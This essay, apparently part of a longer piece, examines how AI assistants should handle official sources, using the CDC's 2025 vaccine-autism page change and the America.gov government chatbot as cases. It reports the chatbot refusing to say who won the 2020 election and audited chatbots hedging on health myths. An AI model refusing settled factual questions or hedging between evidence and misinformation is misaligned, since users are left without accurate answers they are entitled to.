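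The agency bases its case on the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It argues that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" went beyond the evidence. Expert reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The agency also says that no study supports the old claim for any of the seven vaccines that American babies receive in their first year. It alleges that officials made the claim to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

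The evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is stronger, and the CDC acknowledges that reviews found no association with autism. But the agency disputes the underlying studies because they were observational (researchers compared children without deciding who received the vaccine) and might have missed vulnerable groups.

Scientists reply that few medical questions have been studied so much. CIDRAP counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people in seven countries. One Danish study of more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism, found no significant difference in risk between those who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) points out that the CDC omitted this study from its account of the evidence. In 2013 a team looked beyond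 MMR at the total number of proteins and sugars in the vaccines that children received in their first two years, and found no association with autism.

Scientists also object to the phrase "not ruled out". Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation told CNN that no study can show that one thing does not cause another. Strictly speaking, she is right, because a very small effect could always escape detection, but large studies can show that any effect must be tiny. By the agency's standard, researchers could never rule out anything as a cause of autism, even an ordinary food.

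The agency has a point about precision, since there is less research on individual infant vaccines than on MMR, and the old page could have explained this. But it applies a much stricter standard to evidence against a link between vaccines and autism than to evidence for one. It discounts the MMR studies because they were observational, then cites observational correlations between aluminium in vaccines and autism as grounds for further research. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research project had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

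The way the agency made the change also weakens the case for deferring to it. Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, told CIDRAP that its scientists had nothing to do with the new wording. If so, the usual argument that an agency's experts know best does not apply to this statement. Deference should also protect people from doubts that are easy to raise, but here the official source raised one.

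### What each default would have told parents

The reversal tests both defaults on a single question. A deferential assistant would have told a parent on 18 November 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism, and two days later that they might, although the evidence had not changed. A reflexively sceptical assistant would have wrongly rejected the agency's position for years, and been right to reject it only after the reversal. A discriminating assistant would have kept the same answer throughout and reported that the agency had changed its position.

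Even reading the page correctly takes care. Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote secured Kennedy's confirmation in committee, that the CDC would keep its statements that vaccines do not cause autism. KFF Health News reports that the agency therefore kept "Vaccines do not cause Autism" as a heading, but added an asterisk. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports that in July 2026 the agency added that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but left the disputed claim in place. An assistant that received only the heading from a search tool would get the opposite of the page's main message.

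Deferring to officials no longer gives parents a single answer. KFF reports that by early March 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had announced that they would not fully follow the CDC's new childhood vaccine schedule. An assistant instructed to trust the government would still have to choose between two official schedules when advising parents in those states.

An assistant also shouldn't dismiss the whole CDC. After the agency updated its website's information on vaccines and autism, Sean O'Leary of the AAP asked in the Los Angeles Times (2025), "Can we trust what's coming from CDC anymore?" One autism researcher said in The Transmitter that, apart from that update, most of the CDC's information on autism was accurate and helpful. A parent who ignored the entire website would miss good advice about the signs of autism.

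How an assistant explains the reversal matters because most people are unsure what to believe. In an April 2025 poll, 63% of adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines cause autism, but fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) also found that when official guidance changes, people online often cite the change as proof that the earlier guidance was a lie. An assistant that just reported both versions could reinforce that impression. It should explain that political leaders changed the page even though the evidence stayed the same.

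People who think the agency is wrong can use the law it cites. Larson sent the health department a formal request to correct the page, disputing it claim by claim and pointing to studies of between half a million and more than a million children. An assistant could mention such a request as a sign that the dispute is specific and on the record, but it would still have to judge the studies.

### How assistants handle vaccine questions

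No published audit appears to have tested how assistants treat the changed CDC page. The available evidence suggests that assistants mostly have not adopted its message, even though the models that Schuster and colleagues tested tended to prefer government sources.

The models in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* rejected all eleven myths that researchers put to them, even when the user claimed to be a convinced believer. But those models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out before the CDC changed its page, so they had learned from years of CDC statements that contradicted the new version. Most of the assistants that Timoneda tested after the change stayed close to the scientific consensus. The scripts in those tests were about vaccine safety in general, however, so an assistant could do well on them and still hedge about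 autism.

Hedging is the more likely failure. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about vaccines, cancer, nutrition and other subjects in February 2025. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic. According to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, many used hedging language that gave unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. An assistant that hedges this way could quote the CDC's new wording as an official source.

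People who ask AI about health may already be more open to the myth that the MMR vaccine causes autism. HealthDay's *New KFF poll reveals who is most likely to endorse vaccine myths* reports that 35% of respondents who used AI chatbots for health information at least weekly believed it, compared with 20% of those who never used them. The difference remained after the pollsters adjusted for age, education, party and other factors. It doesn't show that chatbots spread the myth, because people who distrust doctors may turn to chatbots instead.

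A good audit would put the same questions to assistants with web search on and off, and record whether they cite the CDC page and what they use it to support. Journalists and researchers have begun this work. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes how a University of Pennsylvania centre tested whether ChatGPT would give evidence-based answers or support vaccine scepticism. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder put 37 questions to the US government's chatbot and found both right and wrong answers. Tests run only after the change cannot show how it affected an assistant's answers.

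*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This shows that chatbots can reject a state's false claims, but not whether they would accept its true ones.

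### The government chatbot and the 2020 election

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot, running on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, that helps people find federal information and services. Reporters quickly noticed that the chatbot contradicted the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that it told the Associated Press that official sources did not show widespread fraud changing the result of the 2020 election. It also said that recent global warming comes largely from human emissions, an idea Trump has called a hoax.

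The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and gave the same response when reporters asked whether Congress had impeached Trump. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the next morning some users got refusals while others were still told that Joe Biden had won. Lotz was getting answers again by the time the article appeared that afternoon.

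The public does not know why this happened. The headline of Weissert's article blames the White House, but the reporting does not establish that. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) notes that on the day of the refusals, the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing official price data. So if someone was trying to stop the chatbot from contradicting the president, the attempt did not work on every subject.

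Experts gave Lotz several possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, said that such questions may be close to the limit of what the models treat as too political, so whether they get an answer varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might also have different limits, or the site might be reusing saved answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, thought the cause could be chance or instructions to align the answers with what the president wants.

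Saved answers alone probably cannot explain the mixture of answers and refusals. The site keeps some answers for up to two hours, and the first refusals came on Tuesday. Answers saved before then should have expired long before Wednesday morning, when some users were still getting answers. Outsiders could narrow the causes by sending the same question hundreds of times over a day. A steady mixture would suggest chance or differences between the models, while a sudden switch would suggest new instructions.

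The episode also shows that deferring to officials can lead to opposite answers when officials disagree. In this case, the president contradicted federal records. The chatbot's first answers followed the records, as a discerning assistant's should, because repeated audits and recounts supported them.

By refusing to answer, the chatbot treated a settled result as a matter of opinion, though it said nothing false. A user who asked on Tuesday and again on Wednesday could reasonably suspect that somebody had interfered, even if the cause was chance. Publishing the chatbot's instructions would help users judge this, but the agency that runs the site did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about them. The government plans to add tasks such as enrolling in Medicare to the site in early 2027. Users who have come to doubt what the site tells them about elections may then also doubt what it tells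 them about their health insurance.

### What a discriminating answer contains

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives two model replies to a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks what the mechanism is. The bad reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated". The good reply says that scientists strongly reject the link and that a journal retracted the original study for fraud. It also offers to explain why the claim fails.

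The good reply would have been enough in 2024. A user who receives it now may look at the CDC's website, find the agency apparently contradicting the assistant, and conclude that one of them is lying. A fuller answer has four parts:

| Part of the answer | Do vaccines cause autism? | Who won the 2020 US election? |
|---|---|---|
| The official claim | The CDC says that studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. Until November 2025 it said there was no link. | Federal records show that Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232. |
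| The evidence for it | Reviews found too few studies of some individual vaccines to reach a conclusion. The CDC also cites correlations, which do not show cause. | Repeated audits and recounts found no significant fraud. |
| Who disputes it, and why | Paediatricians and autism researchers, because 40 studies of 5.6 million people found no link. | Donald Trump, who says that fraud cost him the election. |
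| What would settle it | Large comparisons of children who had different vaccines. Those for MMR have found no link. | Hand counts of paper ballots. Georgia's confirmed that Biden won there. |

The assistant should then say where the evidence points, because four neutral paragraphs would only give the user another even-handed summary. In these two cases, the evidence clearly weighs against the CDC's new wording and supports the federal election records. For a figure on which economists are evenly split, the assistant should say that nobody knows yet.

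Assistants probably leave out the last part most often, although it may be the most useful. If an assistant names the evidence that would change its answer, the user can look for that evidence without having to trust the assistant or the agency. This also helps the user recognise arguments that no evidence could refute. If someone says that a link between vaccines and autism is still possible after 40 studies, the user can ask what another study would have to find to change that person's mind.
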